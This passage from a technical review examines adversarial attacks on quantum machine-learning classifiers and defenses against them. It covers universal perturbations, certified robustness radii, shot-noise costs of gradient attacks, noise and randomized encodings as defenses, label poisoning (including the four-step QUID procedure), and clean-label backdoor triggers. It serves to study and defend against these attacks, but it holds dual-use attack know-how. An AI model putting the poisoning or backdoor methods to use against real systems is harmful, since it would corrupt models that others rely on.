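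Some papers give a faster decline. The review *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) puts the distance to the nearest misclassified state at order 2⁻ⁿ, whereas the bound above falls as 2^(−n/2). The difference comes partly from the choice of distance and partly from an error in Liu and Wittek's conversion from operations to states. Their conversion holds only if the change affects the chosen starting state no more than the average one, but an attacker can concentrate the whole change on the chosen state.

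A direct calculation avoids the problem. For a state with output f, reaching the nearest state with output zero takes a fidelity loss of 1 − F ≈ f²/4, or about 1/(4d) for a typical random state. Since d = 2ⁿ, this loss falls as 2⁻ⁿ. The trace norm, which limits the output shift as described earlier, equals 2√(1 − F) here, so it falls as 2^(−n/2), which is still exponential but slower than the papers suggest.

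### Fooling several models, or one model on many inputs

Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, extended the argument to k models at once. An attacker can reach a share R of the inputs for all of them if

ε² ≥ (4/d) ln[2k / (μ_min(1 − R))]

where μ_min is the lowest error rate among the models. The number of models adds only a term of order log(k)/2ⁿ to ε². For eight ten-qubit models and the same percentages as before, ε rises from 0.131 to 0.159. The proof makes each model fail on all but 1/16 of the inputs, so that the eight exceptions together cover at most half.

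However, the theorem counts an input as vulnerable if each model misclassifies some state within ε of it, and that state can differ from model to model. It doesn't prove that a single altered input fools them all. Another bound in the paper's supplement does prove this if all the models already misclassify some of the same inputs without an attack. In a test set of 100 quantum states, Gong and Deng found five that all eight of their models misclassified.

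In simulations, they trained eight circuits of different designs on handwritten digits and found altered images that each misled all eight at a fidelity of about 0.96. They also attacked models that classify lowest-energy states of the Ising chain. At a budget of 0.18, they could alter 37% of the test states to fool all three models in a group. Attackers who knew only one of the three succeeded less often.

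An attacker can also apply one fixed change to many inputs. If the change is a reversible quantum operation, it preserves volumes in the space of states, and Gong and Deng conclude that it leaves the model's error rate over all random states unchanged, although it can still raise the rate on a finite set of inputs. Their conclusion holds only if each altered state is judged by its own correct label. If the original label still counts as correct, as it does for a slightly altered picture, an operation that reverses every output of a two-class model would raise its error rate from, for example, 5% to 95%. In their simulations, which kept the original labels, one operation made a model misread both a 1 and a 9, at a lower fidelity of about 0.78. On the Ising states, a single operation reduced accuracy to about 50%, where it stayed as the budget grew.

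Gong and Deng also derive a lower bound on the error rate, averaged over all possible correct labelings, and this bound approaches 100% as qubits are added. This is hard to accept when there are two classes, because swapping the predictions of a model that is always wrong would make it always right.

### Real inputs are not random states

The argument assumes that inputs come uniformly from the whole sphere, which is not true in practice. Liao and colleagues consider images encoded with one qubit per pixel. This encoding does not entangle the qubits, and unentangled states make up a zero share of all possible states, just as a line takes up none of a plane's area. An average over the sphere therefore gives no information about these images. A model could misclassify almost every random state near its decision boundary and still be reliable on images.

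To describe realistic data, Liao and colleagues use a generator, a smooth function that turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. Concentration of measure still applies to the random numbers, so some images will lie near a boundary. How near depends on how quickly the generated images change. If no class contains more than half the data, an attacker can fool at least a share 1 − γ of the inputs with a budget above

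ω(√ln[π/(2γ²)])

Here ω(t) is the furthest apart that two encoded images can be when their random numbers differ by t. For half the inputs, the budget is ω(1.36). The number of qubits, n, affects the budget only through ω. If the total change in the image for a given t doesn't shrink as pixels are added, ω for this encoding falls no faster than about 1/√n in the trace norm. At that rate, going from 10 to 20 qubits reduces the budget by 29% instead of dividing it by 32.

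This removes the reason to expect exponential fragility, but it doesn't show that any particular model is robust. The formula gives an upper bound on robustness, and a model may fall well below it. Liao and colleagues note that some classical networks are 10 to 100 times less robust than a similar bound allows.

*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* reports a two-qubit experiment in which inputs along the boundary were vulnerable, while those in the middle of each class kept their labels. This fits the part of the argument about where vulnerable inputs lie, but an experiment with only two qubits can't test how vulnerability grows with the number of qubits.

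### Attackers who can only edit the data

Liu and Wittek's attacker can turn a quantum state into any other nearby state. An attacker who edits a picture before it is encoded has fewer options. Dowling and colleagues examined three attacks of this second kind: a weak change to all the features, a strong change to a few, and one fixed change meant to fool the model on every input.

For weak changes, an input with output f provably keeps its label as long as the trace norm of the change in its encoded state is below |f|. This holds for any circuit, with or without noise, because no quantum operation can make two states easier to tell apart. Under angle encoding, changing each of N features by ε gives a trace norm of about √N · ε. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the output can move by at most about 0.1.

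Under amplitude encoding, the trace norm depends on the size of the change relative to the whole input. Dowling and colleagues conclude that it doesn't grow with N, assuming that typical feature values stay near 1. In a mostly dark image, the same ε is a larger relative change.

The guarantee is useful only if outputs are far from zero. Dowling and colleagues argue that training achieves this, and that the result carries over to new data if the training set is large compared with the number of trainable gates. They conclude that if a model's average margin (the output multiplied by the correct sign) is above 1/2, changes with a trace norm below 1/4 will very probably leave its predictions correct. But a high average doesn't protect every input, since up to two-thirds of them could have margins below 1/4 while the average stayed above 1/2.

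Large changes to a few features have little effect under amplitude encoding. Blacking out one of 256 equally bright pixels gives a trace norm of 0.125. Under angle encoding, however, one feature can turn its qubit from |0⟩ to |1⟩, so protection depends on whether the circuit is scrambling, meaning that it spreads a disturbance from one qubit to many others. If the disturbance never reaches the measured qubits, the output can't change. Dowling and colleagues prove that

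Pr(|f(x′) − f(x)| ≥ δ) ≤ C / [(d + 1)δ²]

where C, the out-of-time-order correlator, measures how strongly the altered qubits can influence the measured ones. Little scrambling means a small C and a low probability of a large shift. This theorem again assumes that the inputs behave like random states, which Dowling and colleagues acknowledge will not generally be true. The protection also has a cost, since a model can't learn from features that never influence its output. Trained circuits tend to scramble.

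A universal attack is easy to find for the one-qubit model because adding π to every input turns cos x into −cos x and flips every label. Larger models also have an operation that reverses all their outputs, but it may need to entangle the qubits. Under angle encoding, editing the data can only rotate each qubit separately. Dowling and colleagues conjecture that separate rotations can't produce a universal attack if the circuit is chaotic. They call a circuit chaotic if the measured quantity, traced back through the circuit to the input, becomes more entangled across the qubits at a steady rate as layers are added.

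Chaos is a stricter condition than scrambling. Clifford circuits, which use a restricted set of gates, can scramble thoroughly without being chaotic. Dowling and colleagues prove that separate rotations are enough for a universal attack on these circuits. For chaotic circuits, their proof covers only attacks that reverse the sign of every output and keep its size. Separate rotations can't closely reproduce such an attack when the entanglement is high.

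In simulations of other universal attacks, optimized attacks on random circuits with more than six qubits did no better than random changes once the circuits were deep enough. Models trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s also became harder to attack as depth and qubit count increased. But a shallow circuit can already learn that task, and highly entangling circuits can have barren plateaus, which make training difficult.

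### Inputs that are already quantum states

When the input arrives as a quantum state, from a physics experiment or over a quantum network, the encoding no longer restricts the attacker. Whoever prepares or transmits the state may be able to entangle its qubits or apply any other operation. The model also needs many copies of the state to estimate its output, and Liao and colleagues point out that an interceptor could replace some of them. If the correct output is 0.17 and the replacements give −1, replacing 15% of the copies is enough to make the estimate negative.

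The recipient could check the states on arrival. Liu and Wittek consider a customer who knows which state she ordered and tests whether the supplier's copies match it. By their calculation, the number of copies needed to detect changes as small as their bound grows as d⁴, or about 10¹² for ten qubits before other factors. Correcting the conversion error described above reduces the growth to d², or about a million copies. This number is still exponential in the number of qubits and could cancel much of a quantum model's speed advantage. A coarser check would be enough for inputs whose outputs are well away from zero.

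Liao and colleagues propose a filter for states that are supposed to encode images. The recipient measures each qubit separately, finds the image that best fits the results, and classifies a fresh encoding of that image. The filter discards changes that no image could produce, but its guarantee weakens as the number of qubits grows. If the smallest image-like change that fools a 20-qubit model has a trace norm of 0.3, the filter guarantees protection against arbitrary changes only up to a trace norm of about 0.0006.

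### Certified robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Certified robustness provides a radius around the input within which no change can alter the prediction. Weber and colleagues derived such a radius in 2021 from quantum hypothesis testing, the problem of using measurement to tell which of two quantum states one has received. The review *Recent advances for quantum classifiers* (2021) describes their robustness condition as tight.

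Suppose a two-class model assigns the state ρ to class A with probability p > 1/2, and an attacker looks for a state σ that it assigns to A with probability 1/2 or less. The model itself would then be a test for telling ρ from σ, since it returns A more often for ρ. But the fidelity of two states limits how well any measurement can distinguish them. If σ is too similar to ρ, the model can't respond to it so differently. For the attack to succeed, the fidelity must satisfy

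F ≤ [√(p/2) + √((1 − p)/2)]²

The prediction therefore can't change while the fidelity loss 1 − F is below

r = ½(√p − √(1 − p))²

*Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Guan and Ying, 2026) applies the same formula to more than two classes by comparing the predicted class with each other class and taking the smallest radius. A probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.2, while a probability of 0.6 gives 0.010. In the one-qubit model, the input 1.40 has p = 0.585 and r = 0.0073. This radius exactly equals the loss of fidelity when the input moves 0.171 to reach the boundary.

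The number of qubits doesn't appear in this formula, so adding qubits reduces the radius only if it brings p closer to 1/2. Adding qubits can still reduce the permitted change to each feature, because small rotations add up under angle encoding. With p = 0.9, the radius allows a change of about 0.21 per feature for 20 features, but only 0.03 for 784.

A user can estimate p by running the model repeatedly, without knowing the circuit. The estimate has shot noise, which makes the certificate uncertain too. With p = 0.6 and 1,000 shots, an error of one standard deviation changes the calculated radius to 0.007 or 0.014, depending on its direction. A cautious user would use the lower end of a confidence interval for p.

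Someone who knows the full circuit can also compute the exact radius by finding the state closest to ρ that the model does not assign to ρ's class. Because quantum circuits act linearly on states, this is a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can solve to a global optimum. Verifying an ordinary neural network is much harder in general because its layers are nonlinear. But Guan and Ying put the running time for a quantum model at order N^6.5, where N = 2ⁿ for n qubits, so each extra qubit multiplies the work by about 90. The problem also becomes NP-hard in general if the attacker can use only pure states, which have no randomness of their own.

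The software tool VeriQR tests each input with a quick formula and runs an exact calculation only on inputs that the formula can't certify as robust. If an input fails the exact test too, the tool returns an altered state that fools the model, and the developer can use that state for adversarial training.

Guan and Ying also report a test on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit superconducting processor. One model distinguished the handwritten letters Q and T, and another detected whether a rotation had excited an entangled 20-qubit state. For ten inputs per task, the experimenters calculated the certified radius from measured probabilities. They then used a version of FGSM that changes only the features with the steepest gradients to search for a successful attack. The exact radius must lie between the certified radius and the fidelity loss that attack caused.

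On the letters, these two values differed by 0.00296 on average, so the certificates were not far below what an attacker could achieve. That gap matters more when the certified radius is small. For an input with p = 0.6, it would be nearly a third of the radius. Ten inputs per task are also too few to establish how robust either model is on the rest of its data.

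## Whether measurement and device noise protect a model

Most of the attacks described so far used exact gradients, calculated on an ordinary computer without the shot noise and device errors of a quantum processor. Researchers have made three claims about how randomness could protect a model: that shot noise forces an attacker to take impractically many measurements to estimate gradients, that depolarizing noise makes predictions harder to change, and that a secret random encoding hides the gradient altogether.

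### What an attacker pays to measure a gradient

Shot noise barely hinders an attacker when the input has a single feature. In the one-qubit model at the input 1.40, the two shifted circuits of the parameter-shift rule have average outputs of −0.985 and 0.985, so one shot of each gives the attacker the right direction about 98.5% of the time.

With many features, the errors add up. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026), in *When cheap gradients fail*, calculate how quickly the cost rises for an attacker who takes one step of length b along the measured gradient ĝ:

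δ = b ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

This is a form of FGSM that limits the length of the whole change instead of the change to each feature. If the loss is roughly linear over the step, the loss rises by about b‖g‖ cos α, where g is the true gradient and α is the angle between g and ĝ.

Suppose the attacker spends s shots on each of N features, which leaves a random error of variance σ²/s in each slope. Nearly all of the combined error is perpendicular to g, because only one of the N directions is parallel to it. As long as the error is small,

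cos α ≈ 1 − (N − 1)σ² / (2s‖g‖²)

The loss therefore rises less than it would with the exact gradient, by

Δ ≈ b(N − 1)σ² / (2s‖g‖)

Solving for s and multiplying by the number of features gives the total number of shots for large N:

R = Ns ≈ bN²σ² / (2Δ‖g‖)

One factor of N arises because there are more slopes to measure, and the other because each slope has to be measured more accurately. For example, if ‖g‖ and σ are both 1 and the attacker spends 100 shots per feature, the measured gradient is about 18 degrees off with 12 features. With 784 features it is about 70 degrees off, and the step raises the loss by only a third of the intended amount.

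If b and the length of the gradient stay fixed, the total grows as N². If the attacker may change every feature by up to a fixed amount, b grows as √N and the total as N^2.5. In the deep circuits that Li and colleagues simulated, the gradient also shrank as the models grew, and the total rose roughly as N³. The table applies each rate to an attacker who moves from 12 features to the 784 of a full MNIST image.

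| Conditions | Growth in total shots | Increase from 12 to 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step length, stable gradient | N² | about 4,300 times |
| Step length grows as √N, stable gradient | N^2.5 | about 34,500 times |
| Step length grows as √N, simulated deep circuits | about N³ | about 279,000 times |

The exponent 2.5 depends on defining success as a fixed shortfall Δ, even though a longer step gives the attacker more to gain. An attacker who only wants a fixed share of the possible gain needs a number of shots proportional to N²/‖g‖², which is again N² if ‖g‖ stays constant. Li and colleagues also get N² for an attacker who wants a 50% chance of crossing the boundary, if the distance to the boundary stays a fixed fraction of the step length.

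Li and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot save shots by measuring many slopes at once in deep, highly entangling circuits, because the number of slopes that can be measured together stays roughly constant as features are added. Their scaling applies to any unbiased method (one whose errors average out to zero), not only to the parameter-shift rule.

### Simulations and a test on a device

The simulations used models with four to ten qubits and images of digits or clothing with 16 to 784 pixels. Each pixel set the phase (the complex angle) of one amplitude, and 200 trainable layers followed. The total shots grew as N^3.00 for digits and N^3.07 for clothing. On the digits, the length of the gradient fell as N^−0.73, which Li and colleagues attribute to barren plateaus. After they removed this effect, the shots per feature grew as N^1.46 for digits and N^1.42 for clothing, close to the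 formula's prediction of N^1.5. The number of classes also rose from four to ten with the number of qubits, so the experiment did not vary the number of features alone.

For full-size digits, the attacker needed about 700,000 shots per pixel to get within roughly 15% of the accuracy drop that the exact gradient causes. That is more than 500 million shots for one altered image, or about 15 hours at 100 microseconds per shot.

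This would be a strong deterrent, but training the same model on hardware would also be expensive. The ten-qubit model has 6,000 trainable angles. One pass over 1,000 training images, with two circuits per angle and 100 shots per circuit, would take 1.2 billion shots. An owner who could afford to train such a model on a quantum processor would spend more than an attacker needs for one or two images.

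Li and colleagues also measured gradients on ibm_boston, a 156-qubit IBM processor. Their model used four qubits to classify digits shrunk to 12 pixels, and they chose 100 inputs that it classified correctly. They ran every shifted circuit 8,192 times, then drew smaller samples from the results to imitate attackers with fewer shots. With all 8,192 shots, the median cosine between the measured and exact gradients was 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. The mean was 0.90, because a few gradients were far off.

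| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy with 2 shots per pixel | Accuracy with 2,048 shots per pixel | Accuracy with exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 46.3% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Measured on ibm_boston | 42.2% | 14.0% | not applicable |

More shots made the attack stronger, as the theory predicts. But two shots per pixel, or 24 in total, were enough to fool the model on more than half of the images. A gradient estimated from so few shots points in a nearly random direction, so the step was evidently long enough to cross the boundary in many directions. Li and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified any point along the step.

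The test used exact values for the model's final predictions, calculated on an ordinary computer, so it shows how noise affects an attacker's measurements but not the victim's predictions. It also used only one input size, so it can't confirm the growth rates.

### Ways around the cost

Li and colleagues state the main limit, which is that an attacker who knows the circuit and can simulate it can get the gradient by backpropagation with little computation. All the circuits they tested are small enough to simulate, and the largest has 1,024 amplitudes. Ren and colleagues computed gradients this way in their attack on medical scans. The need for many measurements can therefore protect only models that are too large to simulate. Li and colleagues expect the same exponents for those models, but they could not test this, and the number of shots needed at a given size may differ.

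Attackers who take several steps must measure a new gradient at each one. Li and colleagues ran five steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small, effective change. To match exact gradients, the attack needed about 600 shots per feature per step with 25 features and about 40,000 with 121. In three of the four models, however, a moderate amount of shot noise made the attack stronger than exact gradients did, by up to 0.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues think the random errors helped the search escape poor local solutions.

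Other methods accept some bias in return for fewer circuits. Simultaneous perturbation (SPSA) shifts all the features at once:

ĝ = [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] v / (2c)

Here L is the loss, v is a random list of +1s and −1s, and c is the size of the shift. This takes two evaluations of the loss however many features there are. But a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient. With 784 features, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.036, so an attacker has to combine many estimates. A small c also magnifies the shot noise, while a large c makes the estimate less accurate wherever the loss curves. Li and colleagues expect these problems to offset much of the reduction in evaluations for highly expressive circuits, but they leave the question open.

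They did test finite differences on six-qubit models. This method, which compares the outputs at two nearby points, beat the parameter-shift rule only with very few shots and only in the design that encodes the input twice.

An attacker may not need the whole gradient. Partly to save shots, the 20-qubit experiment that Guan and Ying describe changed only the features with the steepest slopes. The attacker still has to find those features, but ranking them roughly requires less accuracy than estimating the full gradient, and a substitute model might provide the ranking without extra shots.

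Transferred attacks, which partly succeeded in Lu and colleagues' simulations, require no gradient from the target. An attacker can also try many candidate changes and keep whichever works best. Li and colleagues leave both kinds of attack to future work, so their results show only how difficult one method of attack is, rather than how difficult the model is to fool in general.

### Whether depolarizing noise makes a model more robust

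Device noise might protect the model in a different way, by making its predictions less sensitive to the input. In *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee that grows with the amount of depolarizing noise. They use differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the input can alter the probability of any output.

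Suppose noise replaces the state of the whole register by a completely random one with probability p. With two classes, a class that had probability y now has probability

ỹ = p/2 + (1 − p)y

Each class keeps a probability of at least p/2, so a small change in the input can't multiply either probability by very much. Let τ be the trace distance between the original and altered states, which is half the trace norm used earlier. If the model predicts class A by measuring one qubit, the prediction can't change as long as

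ỹ_A / ỹ_B > [1 + 2(1 − p)τ/p]²

or, solved for τ,

τ < p(√(ỹ_A/ỹ_B) − 1) / [2(1 − p)]

This guarantees nothing without noise, but covers larger changes as p rises. Du and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not depend on any other details of the model, including the number of qubits. That holds when the model measures a single qubit, but for a type of classifier that measures all n qubits, the factor 2 in front of (1 − p)τ becomes 2ⁿ, which makes the guarantee very weak.

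Another result in the same paper shows why the larger guarantee does not mean the model is more robust. Depolarizing noise leaves the one-qubit model's boundary in place, and Du and colleagues prove that it never changes the most probable class in larger models either, whether or not the input has been altered. An altered input that fools the noise-free model therefore also fools the noisy one, at least when there are enough shots to estimate the averages precisely.

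The one-qubit model makes this concrete. The table uses the input 1.40, which the model assigns to class A.

| Noise p | Average output | Guaranteed safe up to τ = | Smallest τ that changes the label | Shots for a 1% risk of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.085 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 740 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 18,700 |

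Noise improves the guarantee this proof can give, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. The guarantee approaches the true distance to the boundary without reaching it, and that distance stays the same. The certified radius in the previous section gives the distance exactly, without any noise.

However, the number of shots the owner needs grows as 1/(1 − p)², as Du and colleagues also calculate. If the owner kept to 180 shots at p = 0.9, the model would mislabel this unaltered input about 41% of the time. Depolarizing noise shrinks measured gradients by the same factor as predictions, so the number of shots an attacker needs grows in the same proportion. An attacker who simulates the circuit without noise avoids this increase.

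Du and colleagues tested their guarantee in a simulation that distinguished two species of iris. Without noise or an attack, the model gave one flower's correct species a probability of 58.9%. At p = 0.5, an attack with τ = 0.02 lowered the noisy probability to 53.0%, so the label stayed correct, as guaranteed. An attack with τ = 0.2 lowered it to 49.4% and changed the label. Reversing the noise formula gives 55.9% and 48.8%, so a noise-free model would have assigned the two altered flowers the same labels as the noisy model did. The reported results don't include an attack on the noise-free model. With only 50 shots, shot noise brought the estimate for the smaller attack down to 44.3%, and the model chose the wrong species despite the guarantee.

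*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* describes the benefit of noise as "drowning out" the attacker's change. Some classical defenses work this way. They add noise to the input and average the model's answers over many noisy copies, which can move the decision boundary away from inputs that were too close to it. Depolarizing noise on the whole register, however, only shrinks the output, including the part that comes from the legitimate input.

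Noise on real devices is less uniform. It may affect some qubits more than others or push them toward 0, which can move the decision boundary closer to an input or further from it. Du and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such noise.

### Random encodings that hide the gradient

Owners can also add randomness deliberately. *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022) proposes applying a random operation V as part of the encoding. The attacker tampers with the encoded state using a circuit whose angles are trained to cause misclassification. If V comes from a 2-design, a set of operations with the same averages and variances as uniformly random ones, the gradients for those angles become exponentially small as the number of qubits grows, a problem called a barren plateau. The paper also proves that random operations acting locally can make the gradients vanish.

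However, the harmful changes still exist. Suppose an altered state σ fools the unprotected model, and the owner adapts the classifier to V so that it makes the same predictions as before. Then VσV† fools the protected model, and the alteration is the same size because V preserves distances between states. An attacker who knows V can find σ by attacking the unprotected model and then apply V to it.

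The protection therefore depends on keeping V secret, which is difficult on a cloud service. V is part of the compiled circuit, so a malicious compiler or an insider at the provider may be able to read it. They are also the attackers best placed to tamper with a state after encoding. A customer who edits the data before encoding doesn't need to know V. A useful classifier must give different answers to different inputs, so its output still has gradients with respect to the original features.

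Similar defenses have failed in classical machine learning. Gradient masking can be a side effect of adversarial training, but it can also be a deliberate defense that makes gradients useless to the attacker. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which showed that adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defense, could defeat such methods with little extra effort. For instance, if a defense adds random steps, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it includes a step without a usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient.

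Razavi-Far and colleagues treat randomized encoding as a form of gradient masking. The comparison fits an attacker who knows V or can edit the data before encoding, but it fits less well if the attacker sees only the encoded state, because averaging over unknown choices of V gives no direction in which to perturb the state. In that case V works more like an encryption key, which could be useful when quantum data travels over a network and the sender shares V with the model's owner. Someone who intercepted the state could still destroy it, but would have trouble altering it to make the model output a chosen label.

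Li and colleagues argue that shot noise also differs from gradient masking because it comes from physics and an attacker can't switch it off. This is true for an attacker who has to measure the gradient. But an attacker can avoid shot noise, like a masked gradient, by simulating the model or transferring an attack from another one. Their suggestion to design circuits with noisier gradients would also make the defense more like gradient masking.

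The randomized-encoding paper also proposes hiding the data in a randomly chosen quantum error-correcting code, which spreads each qubit's information over several qubits. It proves that this can improve robustness against attackers who can only act on the qubits locally, a more realistic assumption than attackers who can apply any operation to the whole register.

A random operation on the whole register adds gates, which introduce errors. Razavi-Far and colleagues put the number of added gates at order n² for n qubits. If that meant 400 two-qubit gates for 20 qubits, roughly 62% of the signal would remain at the error rate of about 0.12% per gate that Li and colleagues report for ibm_boston, before counting errors in the model itself.

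## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can influence the training data can mislabel examples to make the model inaccurate overall, or alter examples to plant a backdoor. Razavi-Far and colleagues distinguish attackers who alter the raw data before encoding from those who alter the quantum states afterwards. The attacks below all alter the raw data, except for one backdoor planted in the circuit to test a detector. A data supplier can alter raw data without access to a quantum computer.

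### Random wrong labels

The simplest way to poison a training set is to change labels at random. Nowmi and colleagues changed half of the labels but not the inputs, and trained their nine-qubit models without noise. Most of the quantum models kept more than 90% of the accuracy they had reached with clean training data, and the worst kept 79%, while the classical network kept only about half.

Nowmi and colleagues explain the difference without crediting quantum computation. They point out that most of the quantum models were much less accurate to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose. They also think that compressing the inputs to fit nine qubits removed much of the detail that a network could use to fit wrong labels.

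Low starting accuracy can't explain every case. The 50-layer amplitude-encoded model started at 92.6% on MNIST and still classified about 90% of the digits correctly after the attack, while the classical network fell to 48%. A likelier reason is that the models differ in how much they can memorize. If the attacker spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other nine digits, half of the 3s still carry the label 3, and about 6% carry each of the other labels. A model that can learn only broad patterns will then learn the right label. At three or four angles per qubit in each layer, the 50-layer circuit has at most about 1,800 angles, too few to memorize 60,000 labels. A classical network with 784 inputs usually has many more parameters. If it memorizes the labels and gives each new image the label of the most similar training image, it will be right about half the time. With only two classes,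 neither kind of model could learn to tell them apart if half the labels were flipped.

As a defense, Nowmi and colleagues tried label smoothing, which makes the training targets less certain. With ten classes and the strength they used, the usual form of smoothing gives the labeled class a target of 0.82 instead of 1, and every other class 0.02 instead of 0. According to their table, this raised the classical network's relative accuracy from 0.51 to 0.59 on the malware data, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 on MNIST. Smoothing did not help the quantum models. When they ran the trained models with simulated depolarizing noise, smoothing sometimes lowered relative accuracy, which for the five-layer angle-encoded model on MNIST was 1.00 without smoothing and 0.63 with it.

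Noise also produced some relative accuracies well above 1. On the malware data, a five-layer model trained on correct labels was 22% accurate under noise, while the same design trained on poisoned labels reached 39%. The lower figure is well above the 4% or so expected from random guessing among 23 classes, though Nowmi and colleagues call it nearly random. They suggest that noise and poisoning partly cancel out. The difference between the two models may also come partly from the training schedule, because the clean models trained for 30 rounds, whereas training on poisoned data ended early if the model stopped improving.

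### Choosing the most harmful label

Random flips are inefficient because the wrong labels contradict one another. Kundu and Ghosh (2025), in *Adversarial Data Poisoning Attack on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era*, use the encoding to choose labels that do more damage. Their attack, QUID, relies on the tendency of inputs from the same class to produce similar quantum states. *Quantum Error Propagation* (2024) restates the procedure:

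1. Pick the share of the training samples to poison.
2. Work out the encoded state of every sample.
3. For each sample in the poisoned share, measure the distance from its state to the states of each class.
4. Give the sample the label of the class that is farthest away.

Nowmi and colleagues use the Frobenius distance between density matrices. For two states without any randomness of their own, it depends only on their fidelity F:

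D(ρ, σ) = √Tr[(ρ − σ)²] = √(2(1 − F))

Suppose a one-qubit model has three classes with typical inputs of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.6. An input of 0.4 belongs to the first class, and its encoded state is 0.07 away from that class, 0.55 from the second and 1.26 from the third. QUID gives it the third label because that class is the farthest away.

The attacker has to know the encoding and be able to change labels, but doesn't need the trained angles or any gradients. The attacker can compute the distances on an ordinary computer. F is the squared cosine of the angle between two input vectors under amplitude encoding of real-valued data, and a product with one factor per feature under simple angle encoding.

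Kundu and Ghosh report that QUID lowered accuracy by up to 92% compared with an unpoisoned model, and by up to 75% compared with random flipping. They also tested QUID with noise like that of IBM's Brisbane processor. QUID still lowered accuracy by more than 50% against existing classical defenses.

Nowmi and colleagues repeated the attack in simulation, comparing each sample with the average state of each class to save computation. The table gives the range of relative accuracy without noise, over three circuit depths and both datasets. The last column gives the results with a defense called Q-Detection.

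| Labels poisoned | Encoding | No defense | With Q-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Amplitude | 0.49–0.74 | 0.51–0.75 |
| 10% | Angle | 0.69–0.83 | 0.65–0.82 |
| 30% | Amplitude | 0.21–0.30 | 0.28–0.39 |
| 30% | Angle | 0.18–0.40 | 0.35–0.62 |
| 50% | Amplitude | 0.09–0.26 | 0.09–0.30 |
| 50% | Angle | 0.10–0.22 | 0.16–0.21 |

At 50% poisoning, the models correctly classified 9% to 15% of the digits and 5% to 7% of the malware samples, not much better than guessing. Random label flips did far less harm at the same rate, although Nowmi and colleagues tested them on the full datasets and used only 700 training samples per class for QUID. The most likely reason for the difference is that QUID gives most of the poisoned samples in a class the same wrong label. When half of the 3s are labeled 3 and nearly all the others are labeled 1, the correct label is no longer clearly the most common.

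The damage at 30% poisoning is harder to explain. The 50-layer amplitude-encoded model's accuracy on MNIST fell from 84% to 19%, even though 70% of each class still had the right label. If one or two classes are farthest from most of the others, their labels would become very common in the training set, and the model might predict them too often. The published results don't include the label counts that could confirm this.

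An attacker could also use QUID's distances to choose labels for a classical network. Nowmi and colleagues describe QUID as specific to quantum models, but their comparison doesn't include a classical network trained on the labels that QUID chose.

### Filtering out poisoned samples

*Q-Detection* (2025) screens for poisoned samples by measuring how badly the model fits them. A small network gives each training sample a weight based on its loss, and training alternates between suppressing suspicious samples and learning from the rest. The method turns the choice of samples into an optimization over yes-or-no variables, which suits quantum annealers, machines that search for low-energy arrangements. The main aim was to make detection faster, but the evidence for a speedup comes from simulations and theoretical estimates, with tests on real machines left for later. Nowmi and colleagues also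 simulated the annealing on ordinary computers.

The defense helped most with angle encoding at 30% poisoning. On MNIST, the ten-layer model's relative accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.47, but it still classified only 26% of the digits correctly. At 50% poisoning, the defense made little difference. Once half of the samples carry consistent wrong labels, the model can fit those labels too, so poisoned samples no longer stand out by their high loss. At 10%, Q-Detection slightly lowered accuracy in seven of the twelve models, presumably because it discarded or downgraded useful samples.

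### Does noise protect against QUID?

Under depolarizing noise with p = 0.01 per gate, the relative accuracy of amplitude-encoded models at 50% poisoning rose to between 0.52 and 0.78, while that of angle-encoded models stayed between 0.11 and 0.27. Nowmi and colleagues conclude that noise weakens the attack under amplitude encoding by disrupting the patterns in the encoded states that QUID uses to choose labels.

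Converting the ratios into actual accuracy on MNIST gives a different picture:

| Model | Clean, no noise | Poisoned, no noise | Clean, with noise | Poisoned, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, 2 layers | 46% | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| Amplitude, 50 layers | 84% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| Angle, 2 layers | 42% | 9% | 42% | 11% |
| Angle, 10 layers | 56% | 11% | 48% | 10% |

Noise had already removed most of the amplitude-encoded models' accuracy, so poisoning could lower it little further. The angle-encoded models were almost as accurate with noise as without it, and QUID reduced them to chance-level accuracy in both conditions. At 50% poisoning, the attack success rate was higher with noise than without it in four of the six cases, so it also doesn't show that noise protects the amplitude-encoded models.

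The encodings probably differ so much because they need different numbers of gates. Standard methods take about 500 two-qubit gates to prepare an arbitrary set of real amplitudes on nine qubits. If each gate keeps 99% of the signal, less than 1% remains at the end. Angle encoding needs only one single-qubit rotation per feature. Noise on the victim's processor does not affect the choice of labels if the attacker calculates the distances on an ordinary computer.

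### Triggers with correct labels

A backdoored model can pass basic tests that a model guessing at random would fail. Huang and Zhang published an attack in 2023 in which even the poisoned samples have correct labels.

The attacker first trains a substitute model and uses a version of FGSM to find one small pattern that pushes many inputs toward a chosen class. The attacker then adds this pattern to some training images that already belong to that class, so checking the labels won't reveal anything wrong. The victim's model learns to associate the pattern with the class, and the attacker can later add the pattern to any image to make the model predict that class.

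Nowmi and colleagues reran the attack with a substitute model of the same design as the victim. They poisoned 10%, 30% or 50% of the target class. They used 700 training samples per class, so 30% of one class is 210 samples. That is 3% of the MNIST training set and 1.3% of the malware set.

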